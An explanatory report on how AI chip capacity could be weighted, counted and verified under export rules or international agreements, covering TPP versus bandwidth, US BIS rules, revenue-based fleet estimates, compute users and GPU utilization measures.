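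Manufacturers now sell large groups of tightly linked chips as one system. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384, described in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), links 384. SemiAnalysis ran Qwen 3.5 at 108 tokens per second for each user and measured 53,073 tokens per second per chip on the GB300 system and 4,154 on H100s. The GB300's throughput per chip was nearly 13 times the H100's, while its total processing performance (TPP) is 3.8 times the H100's. The GB300 also has more memory and a faster number format, so the links account for only part of the difference.

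### Number formats and software

A chip's fastest format doesn't help an owner whose model needs more precise numbers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 generated tokens per second per chip with a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and 9,087 on the same chips with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The chip's TPP score is the same in both cases. A narrow format can also help a chip that cannot calculate in it. The H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but LMSYS engineers stored some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights on it in 4 bits. This saved memory and reduced the data each chip had to read, although the arithmetic still ran at the 8-bit rate.

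Software determines how close a chip gets to either of its limits. In an older test described in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 of its 1,307 trillion operations per second because its software was immature. Chinese chips have had similar trouble. *MindVL* (2025) reports that Huawei's software for its Ascend chips lacked many less common operations and that simple adaptations of programs written for Nvidia chips ran slowly. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of two Ascend deployments, says that moving a program from Nvidia's software is "far from a recompile" and attributes many failures to Huawei's compiler and libraries.

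Sometimes neither arithmetic capacity nor bandwidth predicts which chip will be faster. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, tested an Ascend-type chip, the A910X, and another chip, the BI-V150. The A910X has more than three times the arithmetic capacity and more than twice the bandwidth, but the BI-V150 generated text faster in short conversations. The paper gives no reason, though software is an obvious possible cause.

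Ascend software is improving, though people who work with it disagree about how mature it is. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and points to six software packages that DeepSeek adapted for Ascend in September 2026. Training models has been harder than running them, and in June *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If that succeeds, Ascend chips will become more useful for training while their TPP stays the same.

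### Finer tracking or a simple measure?

One response to these errors is to build a separate model for each type of architecture instead of reducing all chips to a single number. Each model would record what currently limits that architecture in chip design, manufacturing and deployment, and analysts would revise it whenever an innovation removed one of those limits.

One number can misstate what a chip can do because delivered performance falls short of peak performance by an amount that depends on the whole system around the chip. Architectures are also becoming less alike, so the same specification means different things on different chips. Cerebras's main processor is an entire silicon wafer with roughly a hundred times the peak arithmetic performance of an Nvidia GPU, so counting it as one chip is meaningless. Groq's processors don't use the separate memory chips that GPUs rely on, so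 a bandwidth measure that counted only those chips would give them a score of zero. Finally, a trend line based on past GPUs can't predict a sudden gain when engineers solve the main problem with some other design. A government that watched only TPP could miss a new kind of chip that was very useful for AI but scored below every threshold.

These are good reasons for forecasters to collect more detail, but under a treaty, two governments that distrust each other must be able to calculate the same total from facts both can check. Public data sheets list a chip's peak arithmetic rate, and a laboratory can test it on a sample. Detailed performance data are much harder to compare. Golden and colleagues found that manufacturers' tools define the utilization of arithmetic and of memory bandwidth differently, and that some do not report it at all. Similar difficulties helped end Composite Theoretical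 Performance, the old American formula for rating computers.

Even specialists use simple figures when they have nothing better. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, converts AMD chips into H200 equivalents by their 8-bit rate and Huawei chips by TPP. Epoch AI counts H100s and H200s together because Nvidia does not publish separate sales, so a world total that reflected the H200's better memory would require guessing how many H200s there are.

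Under the roofline relation, no chip can exceed its peak arithmetic rate. An H20, for example, cannot perform more than 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, however fast its memory is. A verifier can therefore add up peak rates to get an upper bound on the operations a country could put into training. That total is a poor guide to how many users the chips could serve, or how many copies of a model they could run, because those depend heavily on memory and links.

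### Alternative ways to weight chips

The easiest addition is a limit on memory bandwidth. The US rule of January 2026 already has one, at 6.5 trillion bytes per second, alongside its TPP limit. Bandwidth is also on the data sheet, and the laboratory that tests a chip's arithmetic can measure it. An agreement that capped national totals could add up bandwidth in the same way as TPP. The main extra work is identifying the exact version of each chip. Shan and Patel found many variants of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, although some may exist only for testing.

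Designers would adapt to the new limit, as Nvidia did to the old one when it kept the H20 just under the TPP threshold of 2,400 but gave it plenty of memory bandwidth. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), which models 180 variations of the H20 running an 8-billion-weight model for 64 users, gives some idea of how much the old limit distorted the design. The most cost-effective variation has 104 processing cores instead of 78 and four memory stacks instead of six, and delivers a third more output at three quarters of the cost. If arithmetic grows in proportion to the cores, its TPP would be about 3,160, well over the threshold. A limit on bandwidth would make the H20's approach less attractive, but designers could turn to larger memories, faster links or memory on the chip itself. The American limit counts only DRAM, the kind of memory that sits outside the processor, so it would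 not restrict a design like Groq's.

Separate totals for training and inference (running a trained model) would more directly reflect the H20's weakness in training and strength in inference. 100,000 H20s would count as 15,000 H100s for training, based on peak arithmetic, and as 119,000 for generating text, based on memory bandwidth. Both totals cover the same chips, so adding them would double-count, and negotiators would need to agree on two caps.

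However, training now includes a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the scores. Yan and colleagues used 24 H20s for generating and 24 H800s for learning, and finished 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as with only one kind of chip at a similar rent. Under a strict cap on training capacity and a loose one on inference, a country could buy chips like the H20 and use them to speed up training. Some inference work, such as reading long prompts, also depends on arithmetic. Labeling the two totals "arithmetic" and "bandwidth" would be more accurate than naming them after training and inference, because owners can change what they use their chips for.

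The third option is to run an agreed set of models on every chip and weight each chip by its results. This captures memory, links, formats and software together, which no specification does. But negotiators would have to choose the models, and on the SemiAnalysis results, that choice could make an H200 count as 1.07 H100s or as 13. Running the same test everywhere is also hard. For several of the eight platforms, Golden and colleagues could not run all three of their chosen models on their own hardware, and for some combinations they had only online access.

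Benchmark weights would also go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* found that, in one test, a single software release raised the B200's throughput by up to 1.8 times with few users, but by only 3% with 64 users. In one of their tests, the LMSYS engineers raised the H20's output from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip through software changes alone. If the weights were updated to match such gains, a country could exceed its cap without installing a chip. Without updates, the weights would soon be as far from real performance as the specifications they replaced.

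A cap based on benchmark scores would also give manufacturers a reason to seek low scores. SemiAnalysis asks manufacturers to submit the settings for its tests, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025). That works for a commercial benchmark because manufacturers want high scores. Under a cap, they could submit poor settings or hold back better software until after the test. An independent laboratory would need its own engineers to tune each chip, which would be expensive, and designers could still build chips that did badly on the chosen models and well on others. It would be safer to use benchmarks as evidence for revising the limits on arithmetic and bandwidth every year or two than to have a treaty count chips by their benchmark scores.

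## How does a list of located chips become a verified capacity?

Once negotiators have agreed on a weight for each type of chip, such as its TPP or its H100-equivalents, total capacity is a simple sum:

capacity = N₁ × w₁ + N₂ × w₂ + … + Nₖ × wₖ

N is the number of chips of one type, and w is that type's weight. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. At a weight of about 0.15 each, they come to 223,658 H100-equivalents.

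Errors in the chip count and the weight compound. If a verifier counts 10% too few chips and sets their weight 10% too low, the total will be 19% too low. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out across chip types, but a country close to its cap has a reason to push every error in the same direction. The verifier therefore has to check that each chip is listed exactly once, that its listed model is correct, and that the model is no faster than its manufacturer claims.

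### Counting each chip once

A count of located chips is a count of the secret keys inside them. If a prover copies one chip's key into a second chip, only one of them has to answer pings, and the other can work without being counted. A country subject to a cap could do this to hide capacity. A prover could also move the keys of ten chips into one machine, which can then answer for all ten while the other nine go somewhere else. This would help a smuggler who has to account for chips that have left.

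A verifier could catch collected keys by simultaneously giving every chip at a site a calculation that keeps a whole chip busy for a minute. A machine answering for ten similar chips would need about ten minutes. Copied keys are harder to catch because the second chip never has to respond. An inspector would have to count the chips in randomly selected servers and compare the count with the list, or check each chip's hardware fingerprint on site, which Tee and Happel's method might allow.

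The list also needs a rule for chips that fail. If owners could remove a chip from the list just by reporting it as scrap, they could remove working chips the same way, so an inspector should see the dead chip or its remains.

### Checking the model and its speed

The easiest evidence to obtain is the manufacturer's record of which key went into which product, for a chip's model, and the data sheet, for its speed. A verifier could test both by buying reference chips of a known model on the open market, running the same matrix multiplication on a reference chip and a declared one, and comparing the times.

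Such a test only shows that a chip is at least as fast as the measured rate. A chip can't run faster than its circuits allow, but an owner or manufacturer can easily slow it down, for instance by lowering its clock speed in software, and restore the speed after the inspection. A speed test therefore works well for catching a weak chip declared as a strong one, but under a cap the verifier is more worried about a strong chip declared as a weak one.

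Physical scanning can supply an upper limit. X-rays can show the number of dies and memory stacks in a package, and a laboratory that opens the package can image the circuits and count the arithmetic cores. Then:

peak rate = cores × operations per core per cycle × cycles per second

The SXM version of the H100 has 132 active cores, each performing 8,192 dense 8-bit operations per cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second, for a total of 1,979 trillion operations per second. But the die has 144 cores, because Nvidia leaves some spare in case of manufacturing defects. A scan that counted all 144 would put the limit at 2,159 trillion, 9% too high. The gap is much larger for a chip that a manufacturer has deliberately weakened by disabling working circuits, and the verifier would need to know whether anyone could switch them back on. A scan also doesn't show the highest clock speed the chip can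 sustain, so the laboratory would still have to test that while measuring power and heat.

Opening a package usually destroys the chip, so a laboratory can do it only to a sample. If a fraction f of a fleet is misdescribed, a random sample of n chips will include at least one of them with probability:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips in a fleet are misdescribed, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. However, 1% of the chips can be much more than 1% of the capacity. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared H20s were really B200s, the true total would be about 17,100 H100-equivalents instead of 15,000, or 14% more. Detecting a 1.4% excess with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000. The verifier must also choose the sample, because a prover who chose it would leave out the B200s.

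### When the manufacturer is on the prover's side

The manufacturer installs the keys, keeps the records and writes the data sheets. A manufacturer that wanted to help its government could put the same key in two chips, register a fast chip under a slow model's name or leave a whole production run out of the records.

Sampling chips from working servers rather than from the manufacturer would help with misdescribed chips, but not with unrecorded ones. To detect unrecorded chips, a verifier could look at suppliers, because a finished AI chip usually needs a processor die from a foundry and memory from another company. CNAS describes one such estimate, in which SemiAnalysis inferred from the supply of memory that China could make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Bloomberg's figure for Huawei was 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer chip. Estimates this far apart can expose only very large omissions.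 Access to the suppliers' own accounts would narrow the range, though accounts can name the wrong customer, as in Huawei's alleged purchases from TSMC through front companies.

### The American rule of January 2026

US law already caps the combined TPP of chips and requires independent tests. Both requirements are in a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on January 15, 2026. The rule made chips eligible for case-by-case licensing to China and Macau if they have a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and ship from the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 does not.

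The cap applies to each product separately. The total TPP exported to China and Macau may be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's American launch to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the cap is in effect a limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap rises by one chip for every two more shipped to American customers.

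An applicant must tell BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped in the United States. It must also state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link bandwidth and peak power use, and explain any changes to the specifications since launch. Before each shipment, the independent laboratory must confirm that each of these specifications except power is at or below the stated figure. The laboratory tests the chips in the United States and chooses the sample itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. It is harder for a speed test to show that a chip is no faster than stated than to show that it is at least that fast, and the rule does not specify a method.

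The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places. CNAS doubts that anyone can enforce most of these conditions, partly because a Chinese cloud company is unlikely to report customers against its government's wishes.

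This cap counts shipments, so a chip that breaks or moves to another country after delivery still counts towards the Chinese total. The total excludes the H20s that China bought earlier, Huawei's chips and smuggled chips. An exporter could therefore stay within the cap without anyone knowing China's total capacity. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips separately, and its figure is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap.

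BIS issued a further rule on advanced chips in November 2026, mainly about remote access to chips in other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions no change to the 50% cap, but a news story cannot cover every clause of a 132-page rule. According to CNAS, the administration can amend the cap or approve exports above it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

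### How CNAS got to 890,000 chips

The rule contains no number of chips, so CNAS estimated one from public data.

| Step | CNAS's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025 | 4.3 million | Epoch AI's sales estimate |
| H200s among them | 2 million | CNAS's inference from the H200's release in 2024 |
| MI325Xs sold, in H200-equivalents | 97,000 | Epoch AI's estimate, converted by 8-bit rate |
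| Share sold for use in the United States | 85% | The US share of computing capacity outside China in early 2025 |
| H200-equivalents sold for use in the United States | 1.8 million | 2,097,000 × 0.85 |
| Maximum exports to China | 890,000 | Half of the line above |

The second line is the weakest, because the H200's release date alone doesn't determine the split between the two chips. The cap would be about 680,000 if Nvidia had sold 1.5 million H200s, and 1.1 million if it had sold 2.5 million.

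The 85% comes from a survey of AI supercomputers, in which the United States had 74.4% of the world's capacity and other countries except China had 11.5%. The American share outside China was therefore 86.6%, which CNAS rounded down. The survey covers all AI chips in known supercomputers, and American buyers may have taken a different share of H200s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That would put the American share outside China at a similar 80%, and the cap at about 840,000.

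CNAS also assumes that the cap will hardly grow, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. It further assumes that the government will license only the H200 and MI325X, the two chips covered by a 25% tariff linked to the policy. If the government licensed every chip below the limits, including the H100, CNAS estimates that the maximum would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents. For comparison, CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026.

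None of these figures shows how many chips China has received. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly paused production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. The exporters know most of the numbers that CNAS had to guess, and BIS can demand this information. A verifier with the same legal powers could therefore remove much of the uncertainty, as long as the exporters were honest.

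### National totals under the Diffusion Framework

The United States had earlier tried to set a limit for whole countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration's BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely, shut out China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and allocated every other country 790 million TPP through 2027. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives 49,901.

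A buyer could also import a smaller amount each year without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP (Faegre Drinker, 2025), which is 1,699 H100s. Companies from the middle group that met strict security requirements could apply for their own allowance, which CSIS converts to about 100,000 H100s for 2025, rising to a cumulative 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that.

Because allocations were set in TPP, a country could buy fewer chips of each new generation. An allocation of 790 million TPP would cover about 21,900 B200s or 13,200 GB300s. CSIS describes this as a shrinking cap. The cap is constant in TPP but shrinks in 8-bit operations, since 13,200 GB300s have the 8-bit capacity of only 33,400 H100s.

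The allocation also covered only some of the chips in a country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the count began on January 1, 2025, so it left out older chips. It also left out small purchases and exports to companies with their own authorization. If 30 buyers in one country each used the small-purchase exception in full, they could import 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's allocation. An authorized American company could put up to 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one country of the middle group. For a company with two million H100-equivalents, that would be 140,000, nearly three times the allocation.

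BIS later announced that it would not enforce the framework (Holland & Knight, 2026) and formally rescinded it in November 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). The framework remains a useful precedent because it shows that a government can set national limits in TPP and publish a running total against them. An agreement to limit a country's total computing capacity would need to start with an inventory of existing chips and also count chips held by exempt buyers.

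### Estimating a fleet from revenue

A verifier can also compare a declared total with an estimate that does not depend on the declaration. Epoch AI makes the most detailed public estimates, mostly from company accounts. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides the revenue from each type of chip by the average price:

chips sold = AI chip revenue × share of revenue from that type / average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter, but Epoch AI has to work out each chip type's share from executives' comments, and the prices from press reports and analysts. Small differences in price matter when converting revenue into a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from H100s and H200s outside China through October 2025, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

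Company disclosures allow a few checks on Epoch AI's estimates. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s, and his figure for Blackwell chips works out at 3 million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for the H100s and H200s, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, about 15% too low. The estimate for Amazon, which publishes no chip revenue that Epoch AI could use, was much less accurate. Epoch AI first estimated from data centres and analysts' reports that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

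Analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend 910B and 910C chips ranged from 700,000 to about 800,000. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips in all, perhaps because it left out those with foreign parts. Epoch AI estimated 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 450,000 to 620,000). That range is fairly narrow given how few of the underlying figures come from Huawei.

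Epoch AI says most of its 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Suppose a country has 3 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median estimate is also 3 million, with a range of 2 million to 4.5 million. If the country declared only 2 million, the declaration would still fall within the range. Estimates this wide can reveal that a government is hiding half its chips, but they can't reliably reveal that it is hiding a third.

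By Epoch AI's latest count, about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. The count omits chips from smaller designers, which probably make up less than 10% of the world's capacity, and does not subtract retired chips. New chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a delay of one quarter and puts the capacity in operation at 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since found that the capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held throughout 2026, around 25 million H100-equivalents would be sold that year, bringing the total to about 45 million.

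### Owners and users

Even a perfect register of chips and their owners would not show which companies can use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, own very few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025. The last column is based on the explorer's documentation.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
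|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the estimated 16 million in operation. The other 62% includes chips that Google and Meta use for their older businesses, such as advertising, and chips that cloud companies rent to everyone else. Owners can switch chips between these uses without physically moving them. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, a competitor, as its user.

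Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's capacity in two ways. The first divides the electrical power that OpenAI says it used, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, among its chips. It assumes that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. The second divides OpenAI's spending on cloud services by the hourly price of a chip. The results are close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

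The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies do not publish how they divide their chips between advanced AI and other work, and the boundary is not always clear. It can also be unclear which company counts as the user. When Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for Microsoft's own customers, an analyst could assign the chips to either company. Epoch AI says such choices could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%. An inspector with access to rental contracts could resolve most of the factual uncertainty, but a treaty would have to define "user" first.

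Negotiators would face the same choice with countries. CSIS projected that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. The mix of AI chips that Epoch AI assumes for OpenAI gives about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If half of ByteDance's leased power supplied the same mix, the company would have nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia. National totals would assign this capacity to Malaysia if they were based on location, or to China if they were based on users.

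US export policy now takes both into account. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing to firms headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever the data centre is. They also need one to send such chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. A location check can help enforce the rule for those five countries, but enforcing the rule on where customers are headquartered requires records from the data centre.

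## How much of the installed capacity does useful work?

Capacity totals describe what a fleet could do if every chip ran at its peak rate all the time, which no fleet does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts AI chip utilization anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A million H100s running at their 16-bit peak would perform about 3.1 × 10^28 operations in a year. In that time, they could train about 30 models at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations if utilization were 1%, or about 2,800 if it were 90%.

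A verifier can narrow this range by splitting the gap between peak and useful work into four shares:

useful operations = peak rate × time × powered share × working share × assigned share × achieved share

| Share | A fraction of | Losses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Powered | All chip-hours in the count | Chips in transit, in storage or in halls without electricity or cooling |
| Working | Powered chip-hours | Broken chips and servers under repair |
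| Assigned | Working chip-hours | Healthy chips that no job holds |
| Achieved | Peak operations in assigned chip-hours | Start-up, waiting, repeated work and slow arithmetic |

Each share is a fraction of the capacity that remains after applying the share above it, so each loss is counted only once. When one chip in a thousand-chip job breaks, its repair time lowers the working share. The other 999 chips are still assigned to the job, so the time they spend waiting lowers the achieved share.

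Published figures often don't follow these boundaries. A typical utilization figure for training covers only the time when the training program is processing data. It leaves out the hours when assigned chips were loading files or waiting for a restart. Suppose chips compute for 61% of their assigned hours and reach 40% of peak during those hours. The achieved share is then 0.61 × 0.40, or 24%. An analyst who used 40% would leave out the idle hours, and one who used 24% but also subtracted the idle hours from the assigned share would count them twice.

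### Chips without power and chips out of order

Estimates of how many chips are not yet running rest on an assumed delay. The one quarter that Epoch AI allows between a chip's sale and its first use is the middle of a range from half a quarter to two quarters. The effect on the powered share depends on how fast the total is growing:

powered share = 1 / (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips start running one quarter after they are sold, 80% of all chips sold so far are running. With a delay of half a quarter the share is 89%, and with two quarters it is 63%. If sales levelled off, the share would climb towards 100% even if the delay stayed the same. The delay combines shipping, installation and any wait for electricity, so we can't tell from it how many finished chips are sitting in warehouses for lack of power. Inspectors could count those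 chips on site, and under a capacity rule the chips would count towards the limit anyway.

Broken chips take little capacity away directly. If each chip fails once in five years and takes a day to replace, more than 99.9% of the chips are working at any time. But the chips in a large training run proceed in step, so one failure usually stops them all. At that failure rate, a run on 6,144 chips would stop about every seven hours. At each stop, the developers lose the time it takes to restart and all the work done since they last saved a copy of the model.

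*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Nvidia on 6,144 GB200 chips. Its 711 hours of training were split into 174 jobs averaging about four hours each. The run included several periods of debugging, so hardware faults probably did not cause every new start. If each start took 20 minutes, the run lost 58 hours, or about 8% of its time.

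### Hours assigned to jobs

*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest public study of a working fleet, analyses six months of records from 2025 for 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba. Jobs held 68% of the GPUs before Alibaba changed how it allocates them, and 93% afterwards.

Demand was high throughout, but many free GPUs were in the wrong place. A job that needs all eight GPUs in a server cannot use four in one server and four in another. Other free GPUs had no free conventional processors beside them, or were too far apart on the network for a job that exchanges a lot of data. Departments also reserved GPUs for peaks in traffic and left them idle at night. Alibaba now runs low-priority jobs on idle reserved GPUs and returns the GPUs when the department that reserved them needs them. The records exclude the pre-training of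 the largest models, which runs on dedicated clusters and may waste less time between jobs.

A GPU assigned to a job may still do nothing. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analyzed 40 million records from the same fleet and found that 52.7% of the jobs placed on a server never became ready to compute. These jobs had enough GPUs but did not finish steps such as downloading software and starting up. In a simulation that filled about 98.5% of a cluster, such jobs held 44% of its GPUs.

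Alibaba may waste less than 44% of its GPU-hours, because a job that fails to start may release its chips within minutes. About 80% of the records came from offline inference, which processes large batches of work with no user waiting. Only 42% of those jobs became ready, compared with 92% of training jobs.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the activity of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. In jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the assigned time, often because the job was still fetching a model or preparing data. For another 15%, a program was loaded but doing almost nothing. The remaining 61% counted as active, but this required only one computing or memory signal above 5%. The cluster also does not represent the newest data centres well, because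 only 32 of its GPUs were H100s or B200s.

### Needed operations and repeated ones

The achieved share depends on which operations count as useful. The usual measure for training is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which counts each operation that the model needs once:

MFU = tokens per second × needed operations per token / peak rate

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, over two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. In the backward pass, the program works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations.

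The backward pass needs the intermediate results that each layer produced in the forward pass. Storing them all can fill a chip's memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate each layer's results when the backward pass reaches it. Recomputing everything adds a second forward pass and raises the total from 6 operations per weight to 8. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts all 8, while MFU still counts 6.

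Suppose 1,000 H100s train a model with 70 billion weights on a million tokens per second. Their combined 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^17 operations per second.

MFU = 10^6 × 6 × 70 × 10^9 / (9.89 × 10^17) = 42%

HFU = 10^6 × 8 × 70 × 10^9 / (9.89 × 10^17) = 57%

If the chips had enough memory to keep the intermediate results, and still performed the same number of operations per second, they would process a third more tokens in the same time. MFU would rise to 57% and HFU would stay the same. HFU therefore measures how busy the arithmetic units are, and MFU measures how fast training advances. Inference has no backward pass and normally nothing to recompute, so Baker and colleagues treat the two as equal by default.

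Chips also perform some operations that don't contribute to the result. Programs multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues, this padding increased the number of operations by 2% to 3% on average for large matrices whose dimensions suited the blocks, and by more than 50% for some small ones.

### What "GPU utilization" measures

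The percentage that operators see most often is "GPU utilization", which differs from both MFU and HFU. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool defines it as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. A program that occupies only one of an H100's 132 cores for a full second therefore scores 100%. So does a program that occupies all 132 but spends most of the second waiting for data from memory, as the roofline relation predicts for much of inference.

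A stricter measure, SM utilization, averages activity over the cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). It still doesn't show which circuits inside a core are working. In one clock cycle, an H100 core can perform 4,096 16-bit operations in its tensor cores, the units built for multiplying matrices, but only 256 operations in its ordinary 32-bit units. A program that kept every core's ordinary units busy and never used the tensor cores would reach about 6% of the chip's peak.

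Engineers at Nvidia found a real case in a job training a model for robots on 256 H100s. Someone had left on a debugging option that made the servers' conventional processors check every exchange of data between the GPUs. The job was running the whole time, but its tensor cores were idle for most of each training step. Switching the option off raised the job's tensor core use to 2.5 times its previous level.

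SM utilization can be very low in a fleet that looks full. In Alibaba's fleet, the median was 6% for online inference, which serves user requests as they arrive. Models that generate text or images often fill a GPU's memory while leaving its arithmetic units mostly idle. A second program could use the idle units only if it did not slow the first. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 319 GPUs at a university, found that half of all jobs averaged below 5% SM utilization.

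Surveys that Zhang and Liao cite put average GPU utilization at 5% in more than 23,000 business clusters, and at 25% to 50% in production clusters at companies including Alibaba and Microsoft. Such averages are hard to compare without knowing which kind of utilization each survey measured, and none of them can be used as U in a calculation of operations.

### Achieved rates in training and inference

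Better software can raise MFU considerably on the same chips. *Tessera* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how rearranging the work in five large training jobs at Alibaba Cloud left fewer GPUs waiting for one another and made the jobs run 20% to 33% faster. The highest MFU reported in the paper, 39%, appears below with other recent results and one from 2024.

| Work | Hardware and sample | MFU | Where the figure comes from |
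|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nvidia's internal clusters, two weeks | About 20% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Training | 608 jobs on 8 to 5,888 H100s, August–September 2025 | 25% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Training | A trillion-weight model at Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | 39% | Hu and colleagues |
| Training | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 38–43% | Meta |
| Reading prompts | DeepSeek-R1 on H100s and on H20s, 2025 | 24% and 52% | Calculated from token rates |
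| Generating text | DeepSeek-R1 on H100s and on H20s, 2025 | 10% and 18% | Calculated from token rates |

The last two rows use server speeds that LMSYS and Ant Group reported. The calculation counts 2 operations for each of the 37 billion weights that DeepSeek-R1 uses per token, and divides the resulting operations per second by each chip's 8-bit peak. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, so the true figures are somewhat higher. The H20 gets closer to its peak mainly because its peak is low. These results come from heavily loaded servers, and serving one user at a time gives far lower figures.

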